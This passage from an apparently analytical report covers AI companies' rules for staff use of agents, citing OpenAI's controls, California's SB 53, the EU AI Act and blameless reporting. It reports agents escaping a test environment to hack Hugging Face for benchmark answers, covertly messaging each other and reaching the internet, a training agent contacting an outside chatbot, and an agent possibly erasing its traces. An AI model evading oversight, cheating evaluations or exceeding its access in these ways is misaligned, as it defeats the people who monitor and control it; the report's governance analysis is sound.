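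These controls address several weaknesses of personal use. A sandbox still applies after an agent's context is compacted, whereas Yue's agent may have lost her instruction during compaction, and the logs don't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI can also test different settings in different teams, so it could compare how safety researchers and other engineers behave with the same agent. But the description of the controls comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex, and includes no figures on how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

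### Test agents that reached outside systems

Two months later, OpenAI's controls failed in its research environment. The company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit known software flaws. It had loosened the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an agent escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get hidden answers to the benchmark. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

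According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI used an internal service to fetch software packages. Agents that should have been isolated from each other left messages there as files, and they reached the internet through the same service.

California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

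The July agents were being tested, and no employee was using them for everyday work. But the attack is relevant to staff use because it shows how a company can misjudge where the danger is. The attack came from an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring instead on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest risks.

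OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

On September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. Another new control, which automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet, should help more with this kind of failure.

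### Reviews before staff use and before release

After these incidents, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, which sets new rules for each stage of a model's development, from research through internal deployment to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

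| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI considers it a large change in risk when staff start using a new model, because a mistake can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. According to 日本時事新聞, the company first tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also replays records of employees' past Codex sessions to see how the new model would act. Employees who use Codex must generally keep automatic review on, and OpenAI monitors everything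 its most advanced models do for them, particularly for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

To help decide whether to release a model, OpenAI then reviews how it behaved in real work by staff and the alerts that monitoring raised. The company says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards took longer than planned.

Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview before staff use, but missed its most worrying behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause. In the spring, its guardrails hadn't prevented a few dozen significant incidents among its staff, although none that Anthropic described was on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

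Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The requirement depends on the model's capability, so it may not apply when staff give a less capable agent access to sensitive accounts.

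Developers' policies also differ in when they require tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies commonly specify when to run evaluations, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment. If a company counts only public release as deployment, its staff could use a model for weeks before the main evaluation.

### What the law requires

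California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they govern internal use of those models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

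Before passing the bill, lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a second California Legislature analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it can include only anonymized, aggregated information.

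SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for harm. The California Assembly analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that leaked every email in a researcher's mailbox would almost certainly fall below this threshold. The caption of California's suit against OpenAI cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

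The European Union's AI Act requires the leading developers to adopt a safety policy (Fortune, 2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Unlike California, the EU requires developers to disclose information directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it has deployed internally, but only for risks that come from a model getting round oversight. It therefore doesn't cover an employee's agent that deletes a shared folder by mistake.

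SB 53 and the code leave everyday decisions about staff use of agents mostly to employers. Other laws may still apply, such as privacy law if an agent exposes someone's data.

### Staff comfort as a reason to release

A company that lets employees try a model before its public release will learn whether they feel comfortable with it. Their views should arguably count when the company assesses the model's risks. Employees who have used a model for weeks may notice that it exaggerates or ignores instructions, which a test with fixed questions could miss. They also know how much supervision it needed.

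Staff comfort with a model is a poor reason to release it. Employees work behind controls that customers may not have, they gain if the product succeeds, and they become less watchful the longer they use a model without incident. Their comfort can also be weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a rare but serious flaw. Staff would feel comfortable 90% of the time without the flaw and 80% of the time with it, because most of them would never encounter it. Learning that they are comfortable should then lower the estimated chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9%.

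A specific incident is much more informative than staff comfort with a model. Suppose reviewers would confirm a serious incident during staff use 20% of the time if the model has a flaw and 1% of the time if it doesn't. One confirmed incident should then raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 69%. A sensible rule would therefore let confirmed incidents delay a release, but would still require every test however comfortable staff are with the model. Because staff could block a safe model by mistake or out of dislike for it, someone should confirm the incident first.

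Outside assessors can provide some of the independence that employees lack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publication. Assessors who read employees' logs could learn from how staff use the models without relying on how staff feel about that use. They would still depend on the company for access, and they can't watch a model in as many situations as thousands of employees do.

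### Stricter rules for safety researchers

A company may have reason to hold its safety researchers to stricter rules than its other staff. People may discount a warning if its author ignores it, and outsiders may copy an expert's setup without checking it. Safety researchers may also handle unusually sensitive material, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

Job titles are a poor guide to risk. An engineer who can change a live database could do far more damage with an unrestricted agent than a safety researcher who mostly writes papers. Rules meant to prevent damage should depend on what the agent can access.

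Stricter rules for safety teams could also slow their work compared with the work it is meant to check. Anthropic reported that teams using auto mode made about 25% more code changes. If that gain were real and only safety teams had to work without auto mode, they would make about 20% fewer changes than similar teams using it. Code changes are a crude measure of research, but a company that wants its safety work to keep up shouldn't accept such a slowdown without a good reason.

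Some people also argue that researchers who never use agents understand them less well. The argument is convincing for common failures. Someone who has approved hundreds of permission prompts knows how tedious they are and is less likely to propose a safeguard that depends on people reading every one. A researcher who has only read about agents might also overlook dull failures, such as a false report that a task is finished.

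The argument is much weaker for rare failures. A researcher could use Mythos Preview for a whole career without seeing it hide that it had broken a rule, and would learn far more from reading the whole company's logs. Nobody needs to give an unrestricted agent access to a real mailbox to learn how agents behave, since Valere's researchers learned a good deal from one running on an old computer.

Companies should probably set the same access rules for everyone and also require people who advise on agent safety or approve releases to tell colleagues how they run their own agents at work, including any exceptions they have from the usual settings. Their colleagues could then judge whether habit might be influencing the advice. Requiring them to disclose personal use as well would reveal more but intrude on private life, so that disclosure should be voluntary.

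### Reporting without blame

A company can learn only from the accidents it knows about. Its logs will record some accidents with approved agents, but not those with agents that employees installed secretly, and Pistone thought OpenClaw could erase some of its own traces. The employee may then be the only person who knows about the accident. Someone on the Meta executive's team who broke his rule and leaked a file would risk their job by reporting it.

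Reporting without blame means that people who promptly report an honest mistake aren't punished for it. In American aviation, for example, pilots who report a violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal.

The main objection to forgiving mistakes that employees report is that they may take less care. A company can reduce this problem by still punishing people who hide an accident or deliberately disable a control. The distinction isn't always clear. An employee who installed a banned agent acted deliberately, but may not have meant to leak anything. Punishing them mildly for the installation and not at all for the leak would preserve most of the incentive to report.

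Managers should also expect more reports when a company stops punishing mistakes. Suppose employees have 40 accidents a year and report 10 of them. After the change, they have 30 accidents and report 24. Reports have more than doubled, although accidents have fallen by a quarter. A manager who treated the increase as a failure might end the policy even though it was working.

OpenAI lets any employee propose a safety incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, according to an AI-generated summary by BillTrack50. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

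A formal reporting channel may not be enough if employees are afraid to use it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, warned the company's oversight bodies that their abrupt firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They maintained that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that employees now had to guess what was allowed. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating. But fear can discourage reports whether or not a dismissal was justified, so a company should say in advance exactly which conduct it will punish.

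### Separate accounts and machines

An employee can run an agent on a separate computer to protect local files, give it a separate account to limit what it can reach online, or do both. A separate account also makes the agent's actions easier to trace. If the agent used the employee's account, the log would not show which of them had deleted a file. If something goes wrong, the company can shut down the agent's account without locking out the employee.

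A well-isolated agent is less useful. An assistant with its own empty mailbox can't sort an employee's mail unless the employee forwards messages or shares folders, and over months those exceptions can recreate most of the original access. Extra accounts also need passwords, updates and someone to close them when the employee leaves.

Isolation is easiest to justify for experiments and coding, where the agent can work on a copy. For email, the company could grant access in steps. An agent might start with permission to read one folder, then be allowed to draft replies, and be allowed to send or delete mail only if the work requires it. An agent that can't send mail could still leak what it reads over an open internet connection, so it would need network limits too.

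Companies should supply the separate machine and account themselves. If employees have to buy a computer and spend an afternoon configuring it, many will connect the agent to the laptop they already use.

### Fixed dates for review

A habit that was reasonable with one model can become dangerous with the next. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's July test was "totally normal" and that people in the field had been running such tests for years. In his view, the difference was the models' capability. Nothing in the routine would have warned anyone of the danger, which is a good reason to review routines on a fixed date, whether or not there has been an accident.

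The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 requires large developers to review their published frameworks every year. A yearly review is too slow for staff permissions because new models arrive within months. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A company should also review permissions whenever it gives staff a new model or connects an agent to a new kind of account.

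When reviews are frequent, people can renew permissions as automatically as they approve prompts. To counter this, a company could let risky permissions expire unless the employee explains why they still need them. If 2,000 employees each had ten such permissions and spent five minutes on each, one round would take about 1,700 hours. Requiring explanations for only two permissions each, perhaps those for sending and deleting, would cut this to about 330 hours.

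A review could also loosen the rules. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and a better classifier may protect people more than the prompts it replaces, so a rule that made sense in February could waste time by December. Before each review, the company should write down what evidence would justify more access and what would justify less, so that it doesn't decide based on convenience. Employees could record their predictions at the same time, as in the proposed three-month study, and compare them with the logs at the next review.
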